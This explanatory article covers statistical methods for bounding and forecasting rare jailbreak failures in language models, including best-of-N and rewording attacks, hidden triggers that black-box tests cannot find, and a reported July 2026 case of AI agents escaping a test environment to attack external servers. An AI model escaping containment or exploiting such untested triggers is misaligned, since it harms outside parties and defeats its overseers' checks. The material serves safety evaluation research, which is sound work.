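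Models rarely failed on a reworded prompt after refusing the original. Human reviewers confirmed 19 failures in 3,417 such tests, or about one in 180. The true number could be higher, because they reviewed only the responses that the graders had flagged. The 19 failures came from 11 of the 167 pairings of a model with an original prompt.

Chance probably does not explain most of the flagged cases. When Moshood and colleagues ran the 312 flagged prompts four more times, the graders again labelled about 80% of the responses as compliance. But Moshood and colleagues do not describe rerunning the original prompts, so some of those might also have failed on another try.

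### From a tested wording to an untested one

Suppose a tester samples 10,000 responses to one wording and all are refusals. The upper bound on that wording's failure probability is 0.03%. To extend the bound to another wording, the tester needs to know how much higher the second probability could be. If rewording can raise it a thousandfold, as the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest, the bound for the second wording is 30%. Repeating the first wording more times would lower both bounds, but the tester would still have to justify the factor of 1,000, and nobody has shown that any such limit holds for all wordings.

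If a model refuses one wording of a request, that is still evidence that it will refuse others. Zhou and colleagues calculate that 26% to 58% of requests would have failed in at least one of the five forms if the forms had failed independently, but only 12% to 28% did. Of the roughly 342 requests that GPT-4o-mini handled safely in English, only 24 failed in Chinese. A tester who sees a model refuse the original request can reasonably expect it to refuse most paraphrases, but can't conclude that it will refuse every paraphrase or that its failure rate is as low as one in a million.

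Similarity to known failures can also help locate hidden ones. Among prompts that Qwen2.5-7B had passed five times, Broadwater and Broadwater selected the 10% most similar to prompts it had failed. These contained 2.4 times as many hidden failures as a random 10% would have. But even in their best ranking, the top 10% contained only a quarter of the hidden failures, so a prompt's being unlike known failures is weak evidence that it is safe.

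A tester who wants a bound that covers untested wordings can draw wordings at random from a stated source, such as a particular rewriting program. It is then usually better to try many wordings once than a few wordings many times. Suppose 5% of the wordings of a request fail 30% of the time and the rest never fail, for an average failure rate of 1.5%. The tester can afford 1,000 responses:

| Wordings | Responses to each | Chance of seeing no failure |
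|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% |
| 25 | 40 | 28% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 1 | less than one in a million |

If the model refuses 1,000 randomly drawn wordings of a request, with one response to each, the upper bound on its average failure rate for that request is 0.3%. With 25 wordings, the bound is 11%. A test built on Grok-3's rewrites covers only the paraphrases Grok-3 tends to write, which may differ from those people type. It also would not measure refusal of the four biosecurity requests that Grok-3 declined to rewrite.

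## Can rare failures be predicted from a small test?

If a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its average failure rate. The bound is the same whether or not some of the prompts came close to working. A tester who measures p(x), the probability of failure on each prompt, can tell these cases apart. Suppose the riskiest prompt has a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ and the tenth riskiest has 10⁻⁶. The model will almost certainly refuse both, but the hundredfold difference shows how steeply the risk rises among the riskiest prompts. The tester can use this to estimate the failure probability of the riskiest prompt in a set of a million.

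*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting rare failures from a small test. Engineers use similar methods to predict the size of a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a few decades of water levels.

### A line through the ten riskiest prompts

The tester draws m prompts at random from D, estimates p(x) for each, and converts it into a score:

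ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)).

Riskier prompts have higher scores. Every score corresponds to a probability between 0% and 100%, so extending a line on this scale can't produce an impossible forecast such as 130%.

The tester then ranks the prompts by score. The i-th highest score gets a frequency of i/(m + 1), which estimates the share of prompts in D that score at least as high. With 1,000 prompts, the top ten have frequencies from about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The tester fits a straight line to these ten points by least squares:

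ln(frequency) = aψ + b.

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. To forecast the worst of n future prompts, the tester sets the frequency to 1/n, solves for the score and converts it back to a probability:

ψ = −(ln n + b)/a

p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

On a straight line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. In the example it falls from 13.8 for the 1-in-100 prompt to 9.2 for the 1-in-1,000 prompt, a drop of one third. Taking off another third at each step gives the forecasts:

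| Rarity of prompt | −ln p | Score ψ | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 2.7 | −1.00 | 0.065 |

The worst of a million prompts would fail about 6.5% of the time, although no prompt in the test failed more than once in 10,000 tries. Small changes in the data can change this forecast a lot. If the 1-in-1,000 prompt had a failure probability of 3 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would be 19%, and at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it would be 1.2%.

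The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Its central theorem covers the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles down as the number of draws grows, it must belong to one of three families. One of them is the Gumbel family, in which the chance that the maximum is at most s is

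exp(−e^(−(s − μ)/β)),

where μ and β set the position and the spread. When s is large, the chance of exceeding it is close to e^(−(s − μ)/β). The logarithm of that chance is −(s − μ)/β, which is a straight line in s.

The theorem doesn't determine which family a language model's scores belong to. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel family partly by analogy with training, where the logarithm of a model's prediction error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of computing power. They suggest that searching through more prompts is like using more computing power. The analogy is a reason to try the method, but only tests can show whether it works.

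### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on 19 requests for information about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained to be helpful without refusing, write 100,000 prompts for each request. They measured p(x) on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, then used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p(x) among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

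For each request, the researchers wrote one harmful sentence and calculated the probability that the model would respond with exactly that sentence. This takes a single pass through the model, however small the probability is. Sampling enough responses to measure a probability of one in a million would have taken far too much computation.

The forecasts were within one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of the true value 72% of the time. The comparison method was a log-normal fit, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. Averaging the published errors over the different numbers of future prompts gives:

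| Prompts in the test | Mean error of the line, in orders of magnitude | Mean error of the log-normal fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Larger tests improved the line's forecasts much more than those of the log-normal fit, probably because the top ten of 1,000 prompts lie further into the tail than the top ten of 100. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the actual value.

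The remaining errors could be very large. The mean error over all test sizes was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If 72% of the same forecasts were off by less than one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 on average, a factor of about 3,000. The direction of the errors is more reassuring, since forecasts that are too low are more dangerous for a developer, and the line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

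The method can also forecast the share of prompts whose p(x) lies above a threshold. To test this, Jones and colleagues gave the model the start of the harmful sentence and measured the probability that it would continue with a key word, such as an ingredient. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, compared with several thousand for the log-normal fit.

Both measures are proxies for the probability of a harmful response. A model can word the same instructions in many ways, so the probability of one specific sentence usually greatly underestimates the probability of a harmful response. The prompt most likely to produce that sentence also may not be the most dangerous one.

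A smaller experiment came closer to measuring p(x) itself. Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 prompts per request, and counted a response as a failure if the key word appeared anywhere in it. The forecasts of the highest p(x) were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 1.5. Assuming that the highest value in the test would remain the highest gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The forecast gave warning in 75% of the cases where no test prompt had failed half the time but a later one did.

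These errors are much smaller partly because there was less room for error. With 100 responses to a prompt, the lowest nonzero failure rate a tester can record is 1%, and the highest is 100%. The experiment supports the method for failures that are already fairly common on the riskiest prompts, but it provides little evidence about forecasts that start from probabilities like 10⁻⁶.

### Where the line goes wrong

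Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and future prompts from the same distribution, so their results don't cover changes in how people use a model, or attackers who adapt their prompts to its refusals. The experiments also extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts and expects a billion queries would need to extrapolate by six.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots. They measured the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The method's forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Beginning with an offensive word isn't the same as helping with a harmful request, but this result is a reason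 not to rely on the method's tendency to overestimate.

Schwarzer and Niekum identify two conditions for an accurate forecast. First, the points must stay close to a straight line well beyond the tested range. The forecast is too high if the scores follow a normal distribution, because the true curve flattens, and too low if the distribution has a heavier tail. Second, chance must not move the fitted line much, since any ten prompts give a slightly different line. With the frequencies i/(m + 1), random variation in the top ten tends to push the forecast up, which may partly explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

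The test must also include the kinds of prompts that will be riskiest in use. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that always gets the model to comply. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no such prompt, while a million queries would contain about 100. If the test contains none, its ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, and no line or other curve fitted to those scores could reveal the trick.

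Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the line used for forecasting fits better. They told a small model never to reveal a password, then fine-tuned it to reduce the forecasts' error. On new passwords, the squared error fell by a factor of about 60, and the highest probability of a leak fell too. But when they trained without a safeguard against making the model riskier, the forecasts improved while the highest leak probability rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The method has been tried only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

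### Predicting the worst untested rewording

Angell and colleagues made a simpler prediction with Grok-3's 7,725 rewordings. They had used importance sampling to estimate the probability of a harmful response to each one, so they did not have to rely on a fixed sentence. They then used a random 30% of the rewordings as a test to predict the other 70%.

Let F(t) be the share of tested prompts with p(x) at or below a threshold t. If new prompts come from the same distribution, the chance that at least one of n exceeds the threshold is

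1 − F(t)ⁿ.

For example, if 1% of the tested prompts have a failure probability above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the next 100 prompts will too. Angell and colleagues found that such predictions closely matched the results on the held-out rewordings.

This formula can't predict a prompt riskier than any in the test. F(t) is 1 above the highest tested p(x), so the predicted chance of seeing such a prompt is zero however many prompts users send. Because 70% of the rewordings were held out, there was a 70% chance that the riskiest one was in the held-out part, in which case its predicted chance would have been zero. Angell and colleagues mention extreme value theory as a way to extend such predictions, but did not fit a tail themselves.

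The split also made the task easier. The paper describes a random split without saying that the 25 wordings of each request were kept together. If they weren't, the chance that all 25 wordings of a request landed in the held-out part was 0.7²⁵, or about 1 in 7,500, so almost every request would have had wordings in both parts. The result is good evidence that a tester can predict the risk of new wordings of requests already tested. To test predictions for new requests, the researchers could have used all the wordings of 93 requests to predict those of the other 216.

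### Predicting the effect of more attempts

An attacker can also keep trying the same request until the model complies. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a much smaller number of attempts, n, to predict how many requests on a list the model will comply with at least once in N attempts.

Let θ be the chance that one attempt at a particular request succeeds. An attempt here can include a freshly altered wording as well as a new response. Feng and colleagues assume that attempts are independent and that the values of θ across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The chance of seeing k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is then

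Pr(k) = (n choose k) · B(k + α, n − k + β)/B(α, β),

where B is the beta function. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The tester counts the successes for each request and finds the α and β that make the counts most likely.

A request with a given θ survives N attempts with probability (1 − θ)ᴺ. Averaging this over the beta distribution gives the expected share of requests that survive:

B(α, β + N)/B(α, β) ≈ [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α),

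where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of factorials to fractions. Feng and colleagues usually got better results by starting from the share that had already failed in the test, S(n), and using only α from the fit:

S(N) = 1 − [1 − S(n)] · (n/N)^α.

Suppose 60% of requests have failed after 100 attempts each, and α is 0.3. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the 40% that have not failed by 0.1^0.3, or about 0.5. That leaves about 20%, so the forecast is that about 80% will fail.

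A simpler method would treat each request's observed success rate as its true θ. A request with no successes in 100 attempts would get a θ of zero, and the tester would predict that it never succeeds. The beta distribution allows such a request to have a small positive θ that 100 attempts were too few to reveal.

Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on 159 HarmBench requests, using three attacks, two models and two graders. From 100 attempts per request, their method predicted the percentage of requests that failed within 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simpler method. Its largest average error came from an attack on GPT-4.1-mini that randomly scrambles and capitalises letters, where the forecast was 82.5% and the true figure was 88.6%.

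The number of attempts can also change which attack looks more dangerous. On a single attempt, letter scrambling succeeded less often against GPT-4.1-mini than an attack that adds machine-written text to the request. By 15 attempts, letter scrambling succeeded more often.

### The dispute over power laws

The formula for surviving requests is a power law, because N appears raised to a fixed exponent. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) had already reported a similar pattern,

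−ln S(N) = aN^(−b),

and used it to forecast the success of an attack with a tenth of the samples.

This was surprising because the chance that a single prompt survives falls exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explained that the power law appears only in the average over prompts. Attacks succeed early on the most vulnerable prompts, and the remaining prompts have lower success rates, so the average falls more and more slowly. Its rate of decline depends on how many prompts have success rates close to zero.

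Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) argued in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* against fitting the power law directly. The points on the curve all come from the same responses, so their errors are related, and a short test may end before the long-run slope appears. Some fitted lines predicted success rates above 100%. Kazdan and colleagues used a beta-binomial fit and took most of their samples from the prompts with the fewest successes, because those prompts determine the success rate after many attempts. Their method assumes a fixed success probability for each prompt, so it doesn't cover attackers who learn from earlier refusals.

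*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, September 2026) found that success over many attempts does not follow a fixed power law, because the exponent rose from about 0.1 to above 2 as the number of attempts grew. When the exponent rises, refusals fail faster than the beta-binomial formula predicts. The results from Feng and colleagues are consistent with this: nine of their twelve forecasts for 1,000 attempts were too low, most only slightly.

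### What these forecasts assume

All these methods need test prompts that represent future use and a grader that recognises failures. They also need independent observations. If the ten highest scores belong to rewordings of two requests, for instance, the line rests on much less evidence than ten points suggest. The forecasts then add assumptions that the rule of three does not need:

| Method | What the tester measures | What the method gives | Added assumption |
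|---|---|---|---|
| Rule of three | One pass or failure per prompt | Upper bound on the average failure rate | None |
| Line through the top ten | p(x) for every prompt | Estimate of the highest p(x) among n prompts | The tail stays straight beyond the test |
| Beta-binomial fit | Successes in n attempts per request | Estimate of the share of requests that fail within N attempts | Success rates follow a beta distribution |

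The added assumptions can make a small test look far more informative. In the example with 1,000 prompts, averaging p over the whole fitted curve gives a failure rate of about 1.3 in a million. At that rate, a million queries would have a 73% chance of producing at least one failure. The rule of three gives only an upper limit of 3,000 in a million, which is more than 2,000 times as high.

If one prompt in 10,000 uses a trick that always works, the true rate is at least 100 in a million. The forecast would then be too low by a factor of more than 75, but the bound from the rule of three would still be correct. That bound is so high because it covers anything that a random test of 1,000 prompts could easily have missed.

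The line through the top ten also lacks a confidence level like the rule of three's 95%. Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. Their method was within a factor of ten 72% of the time on one set of requests, but this does not give a confidence level for another set. Feng and colleagues do give confidence intervals, but these hold only if the beta distribution is right.

The beta-binomial fit also needs some observed failures. If a model refuses every attempt at every request, the best fit gives every request a success rate of zero and forecasts that the model will never fail. A tester who observes no failures can still use the rule of three. The line can also work if the tester can measure p(x) for prompts that the model almost always refuses.

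## What does an average failure rate say about the worst prompt?

If a model refuses all 1,000 prompts in a test, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its average failure rate on D is at most 0.3%. Someone worried about the worst prompt wants to know how high p(x) could still be for a single prompt x. The average is a sum of terms D(x) · p(x), none of them negative, so no term can be larger than the whole sum:

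D(x) · p(x) ≤ mean, and therefore p(x) ≤ mean/D(x).

For a prompt that makes up 1% of D, this gives a limit of 30%. For a prompt that makes up 0.3% of D or less, it gives 100%, which is no limit. Almost any single wording of a harmful request makes up much less than 0.3% of D.

Suppose D spreads its probability evenly over a billion wordings. An average failure rate of 0.3% could then mean that 3 million wordings fail every time. If the tester draws 3 million prompts without a failure, the bound on the average falls to one in a million, but 1,000 wordings could still fail every time. The upper limit on the worst p(x) stays at 100% until the tester has drawn about 3 billion prompts, three times the number of wordings.

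### The next thousand prompts

At an average failure rate of 3/n, the chance of n refusals in a row is

(1 − 3/n)ⁿ ≈ e⁻³ ≈ 5%.

After n tests with no failures, the rule of three sets a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. By the same calculation, if the true rate is 3/n, which the developer's test leaves open, the next person who draws n prompts from D has about a 95% chance of finding a failure. So a developer who has tested 1,000 prompts without a failure can't rule out that an outsider who tests another 1,000 will very probably find one.

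The 95% assumes the highest failure rate that the test doesn't rule out, so it is not a forecast. Under the uniform prior used earlier, the outsider has about a 50% chance of finding a failure in 1,000 random prompts. If ten outsiders each send 1,000, the chance that at least one finds a failure is 91%.

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* describes a related symmetry for bugs in ordinary software. In its model, the failure rate after t hours of random testing and fixing is about K/t, where K depends on the initial quality of the code. If a change makes every bug λ times harder to find, attackers need λ times as long to find a given bug. But the developer's testing is also λ times less effective and leaves more bugs behind, which cancels the benefit. By this reasoning, limiting how many prompts outsiders can send protects a model only because the developer can test it without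 the same limit.

The symmetry breaks down when there are many failures and each one is very rare. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson imagines a program with a million bugs, each of which appears about once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that these include the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from the other numbers.)

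Anderson mentions that a single fix may remove many bugs, which could ease the problem. This may help AI developers more than it helps most programmers, because training a model to refuse one wording often affects its responses to similar ones. If each fix covered only the exact wording that failed, the developer in a case like Anderson's would have little hope.

### People who search do not draw at random

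So far the outsider has drawn prompts from D, as the tester did, but someone who wants harmful help will choose prompts that seem likely to work. Suppose the failing prompts make up one in a million of D, and a developer has tested 3 million prompts without a failure. If one in a hundred of the prompts an outsider tries is a failing prompt, the outsider has a 95% chance of finding one within 300 tries. The developer's bound is correct for D, but it doesn't limit this outsider's success rate, because the outsider draws from a different distribution.

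Outsiders don't need to be more skilled than the developer's testers for this to happen. Anderson notes that a program can seem very reliable after one person has tested it extensively, then show several bugs soon after a second person starts. Each tester has their own habits and keeps returning to the same kinds of test. These habits can also make a person worse than a random draw at finding failures, if they keep trying variations of an idea that the model handles well.

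### Two models that pass the same test

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how wrong a tester's estimate can be when the test prompts differ from the prompts the model receives in use. Srivastava compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on a set of inputs called triggers, where it fails. A tester who sees only the models' responses can't tell them apart until one of the prompts is a trigger.

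A trigger can be an ordinary condition rather than a secret code. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and then sold to someone in a snowy region. Snow is the trigger, and that driver encounters it on nearly every trip.

The theorem for passive testers, who draw their prompts at random, uses four quantities:

- m is the number of test prompts, drawn independently.
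- ε is the largest probability that a test prompt is a trigger.
- δ is the smallest probability that a prompt in actual use is a trigger.
- L is the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a failure counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, L = 1 means that the unsafe model always fails on triggers and never fails elsewhere.

The chance that m test prompts include no trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ, and in that case both models produce the same results. If the two models are equally likely, anyone who has to say which one they tested will be wrong with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵐ/2. The models' failure rates in use differ by at least δL, so an estimate that falls nearer to the wrong model's rate is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying the two gives the bound:

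expected error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ.

Whatever method the tester uses to turn results into an estimate, its expected error is at least this large for one of the two models. With ε = 10⁻⁴, m = 1,000, δ = 0.2 and L = 1, the bound is

(0.2/4) · (0.9999)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05 · 0.905 ≈ 0.045,

or 4.5 percentage points. The true failure rate in use is either 0% or 20%, and there is a 90% chance that the test contains no trigger.

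In this example the tester can't actually get the error as low as 4.5 points. The best strategy is to estimate 9.5% whenever the test contains no failure, which gives an expected error of 9.5 points for either model. More prompts help, but slowly at first:

| Test prompts (m) | Chance of no trigger | Srivastava's lower bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5 points |
| 10,000 | 37% | 1.8 points |
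| 30,000 | 5% | 0.25 points |

The error is large because triggers are 2,000 times as common in use as in the test. If the tester drew prompts from the operational profile instead, ε would rise to 0.2, the same as δ. A test of 1,000 prompts would then include about 200 triggers, and the bound would be practically zero. The theorem therefore shows the risk of testing on the wrong distribution. This matters for the worst prompt because people who search for failures create this kind of mismatch by sending prompts that were rare in the test.

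A tester can also adapt, choosing each prompt in the light of earlier responses. For this case Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible inputs, so that every new prompt has the same chance ε of being one, however cleverly the tester chose it. The bound becomes

expected error ≥ (εL/4)(1 − mε).

With the same numbers, this bound is 0.0000225, about 2,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It contains ε where the passive bound has δ because randomly scattered triggers are, on average, as rare in use as in the test. The theorem shows that adaptive testers gain little against such a model, but not that their error would be several percentage points.

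Srivastava uses cryptography to construct triggers that are common in use but that an adaptive tester has almost no chance of finding. Whoever supplies the inputs in use holds a secret key for making triggers, and the tester does not have this key. The proof relies on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also requires that the tester cannot run the model's internal trigger check separately.

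Srivastava constructed the models in these theorems to be as hard to test as possible, and says the theorems do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way. There is some evidence that real failures are easier to find than randomly scattered triggers. Broadwater and Broadwater, for example, found hidden failures more often among prompts similar to known failures, but a tester who has seen only refusals has no known failures to start from.

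### One failure refutes the claim

A single failure refutes the claim that no prompt will make a model fail, but refusals on some prompts don't show that the model will refuse on the others. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) expresses this in mathematical logic. "This system has a flaw" is a Σ₁ statement, which says that some case passes a check, so one example proves it. "This system has no flaw" is a Π₁ statement, which says that every case passes a check, so no finite list of examples can prove it unless the list is known to be complete.

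Kang and Kim also consider a search that tries a fixed number of candidates and then stops. Any flaw it finds is real. If it finds none, there may be no flaw or the search may have stopped too early, and the record of failed attempts looks the same in both cases. A more skilled searcher will find more flaws in the same number of tries, but finding none still doesn't prove that none exist.

They apply this to an incident in July 2026, when AI agents escaped from an isolated test environment at OpenAI and attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents combined several flaws that no test had covered.

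A language model accepts prompts only up to some maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is finite and someone could in principle check them all. Kang and Kim accept this for real computers, which have limited memory, but argue that nobody could carry out the check. There are about 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of just 20 tokens, so covering them all requires a proof that doesn't go through them one by one.

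*BarrierSteer* (2026) describes a safeguard that steers a model's internal activity away from states associated with unsafe text. The paper states that the safeguard has no worst-case guarantee, partly because the safety data are finite while the number of possible responses is enormous, and partly because an internal state can look safe and still lead to unsafe text.

One failure does not refute the claim that p(x) is at most 1% for every prompt, because sending 10,000 prompts once each would produce about 100 failures if every prompt failed 1% of the time. The tester has to send the suspicious prompt again. If its p(x) were 1%, two or more failures in ten new responses would happen only 0.4% of the time, so that result would be strong evidence against the claim. A tester who rechecks hundreds of suspicious prompts needs a stricter standard, because a few would fail at least twice by luck.

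Kang and Kim also assume that a program can determine with certainty whether each case is a violation. Deciding whether a response is harmful often takes human judgement, and Moshood and colleagues' reviewers confirmed few of the failures that graders had flagged.

Pessimistic claims are hard to test too. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, points out that no observation can refute the prediction that a system will be broken, unless the prediction includes a deadline. Herley used a password of six lowercase characters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident. Someone who had predicted that an attacker would guess it could still say that it hasn't happened yet. Herley worries that security rules pile up because a new attack can justify adding a precaution, but nothing can show that a precaution was unnecessary.

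"Someone will eventually get this model to comply" has the same defect. A claim about what a particular group can achieve in a stated number of attempts can be tested, because the group could do better or worse than claimed.

### When the average is the right measure

Most people who send a model harmful requests probably do not search systematically for a wording that works. For a given number of their requests, the expected number of failures depends only on the average failure rate over the prompts they send. A prompt that always fails but makes up one in a trillion queries adds one expected failure per trillion queries. If a developer lowers the average from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of failures falls by 90%, even if the worst prompt still fails every time.

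Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) make a similar distinction in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. They say that software reliability methods can handle accidental security breaches, because these arise during use just as other failures do, but that deliberate attacks need a different treatment.

A model whose worst prompt takes an expert a month to find is much safer than one whose worst prompt takes a teenager five minutes, although the maximum of p(x) may be 100% for both. People who work in security often say that an attacker needs only one flaw while the defender has to be perfect. *The worst truism in information security* objects that this saying suggests anything short of perfection is worthless, and the objection seems right for refusals too.

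### Claims with a search budget

Littlewood and colleagues propose capturing that difference by measuring an attacker's effort. Time in service is a poor measure, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach. Effort can include money, hours, skill, and practice on a different system. A developer could then state the average effort needed for a breach, or the probability that the system withstands a given amount of effort.

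Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden tried to measure this by asking students to break into a computer system. According to the *Conference Report* of a 1996 meeting on computer assurance, the breaches appeared to follow an exponential distribution with a mean of four hours. If that held for other attackers like these students, the system would have a 78% chance of resisting one hour of effort and a 14% chance of resisting eight.

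A similar claim for a language model might be that a team of a stated skill, working for 40 hours, has at most a 10% chance of getting the model to comply with any request on a list. This is still a kind of worst-case claim, because it covers the worst prompt such a team can find. The rule of three applies if the tester counts each team as one observation, however many prompts it sends, because each prompt depends on the responses to earlier ones. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is at most 10%, 29 independent teams must all fail. If only five teams try and all fail, the upper bound on the next team's chance of success is 45%.

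The teams must also resemble the people the developer is worried about, and they must work separately. Five teams that use the same software and have read the same papers may provide little more evidence than one team. The claim covers only 40 hours of effort, and extending it to 80 requires a model of how success grows with effort, like the forecasts for repeated attempts described earlier. The claim can also go out of date quickly, because once one team publishes a prompt that works, everyone else can reuse it with almost no effort.

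### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Few developers can hire 29 teams. More often, a few experts search for a while and find nothing. This is evidence that failures are hard to find, but to turn it into a probability, we need to know how likely the experts were to find a failure if one existed.

The search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in June 2009 with 228 people aboard, shows how the calculation works. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they were asked to make a map of where the wreck might be after two years of unsuccessful searching. They represented the possible locations by 75,000 points. For each point n they estimated d(n), the probability that the earlier searches would have found the wreck if it was there, and updated its weight w(n) by Bayes' theorem:

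new w(n) = [1 − d(n)] · w(n) / Σ [1 − d(k)] · w(k), summed over all points k.

An unsuccessful search lowers the weight of the places it covered, but not to zero unless the search was certain to detect a wreck there. The 2011 search used a map weighted this way and found the wreck within a week. *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) suggests that an earlier search, which listened for the plane's underwater beacons, had probably passed over the site without detecting anything. If the investigators had ruled out that area, they would not have found the wreck.

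The wreck had to be somewhere within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position, whereas a model may have no failing prompt of the kind the experts are looking for. Let q be the probability, before the search, that such a prompt exists, and d the probability that the search would find one if it did. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that one exists is

q(1 − d)/(1 − qd).

| Chance that the search would find an existing failure (d) | Starting from q = 50% | Starting from q = 99% |
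|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 99% |
| 50% | 33% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 91% |

The same unsuccessful search can therefore leave the probability at 9% or 99%, depending on q and d. Stone and colleagues could base their estimates on nine earlier accidents, the drift of recovered bodies and the performance of the search equipment, but they still had to choose the weights of their three main scenarios by judgement. Nobody has a comparable map of where a language model's failures lie. A developer could estimate d by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the model and counting how many the experts find, but natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

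Without q and d, a developer can still report who searched, for how long, and what they found. Comparisons are easier to interpret than single results. If a team gets one model to comply with a harmful request within an hour but fails with another model after a month of trying, the second is very probably harder for that team to break, however likely it is that a failing prompt exists.

### Testing near the boundary

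Testers can also learn more from each response by looking for prompts that the model refuses about half the time. If the model refuses a prompt with probability p, the information one response gives about the model's position on a scale of difficulty is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a prompt that the model refuses half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it refuses 99% of the time.

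*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* builds a test on this principle. It uses the Rasch model, which psychologists developed for exams. Each language model has an ability θ, each prompt has a difficulty β, and

Pr(pass) = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

The researchers estimated the difficulty of 293 harmful prompts from the responses of nine open models, with 40 attempts per model on each prompt. If a new model is too strong or too weak for these prompts, a program searches for others that the model passes about half the time. The original nine models scored between −0.76 and 1.05 on refusing harmful requests. Three of the five new models tested scored above that range, and the strongest, Falcon-H1R-7B, scored 3.28 after the additional search.

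A fixed list of easy prompts would have given all of the strong models pass rates close to 100%, so the search makes them easier to compare. It is less informative about the worst prompt, because it targets prompts that fail half the time and skips those that always fail. The Rasch model also assumes that a prompt that is harder for one language model is harder for all of them, so it can't represent a weakness that only one has. For the prompts found by the search, the Rasch model's predicted pass rates typically differed from the observed ones by 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the language model. With 40 attempts per prompt, chance alone would produce differences of about 8 points.

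Rewording can also overturn refusals more easily for some requests than for others. In Heverin's study of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, it often got the models to write texts such as ransom notes that they had refused to write, but it never got either model to produce working malicious software. A single refusal score would hide this difference. The result for malicious software is encouraging, but it comes from only 25 variants of each prompt, and a more persistent search might have found one that succeeded.

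## What do formal certificates of language model safety guarantee?

An unsuccessful search shows only that the people who searched did not find a failure. A certificate shows more because its mathematical argument covers everything in a stated range, including prompts and responses that nobody tried. The range is therefore the first thing to check. Researchers have produced certificates for a distribution of prompts, for every response to one prompt, and for every small change to one prompt.

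### A distribution of prompts

Lumos, a language designed by Chaudhary and colleagues, lets a tester write a prompt distribution D as a short program. One of their examples tests three-turn conversations. The tester supplies a graph in which each node is a harmful question and lines join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a random neighbour, then to a neighbour of that one, never using a question twice. It sends the three questions to the model in order, and the conversation passes only if a grader judges all three responses safe.

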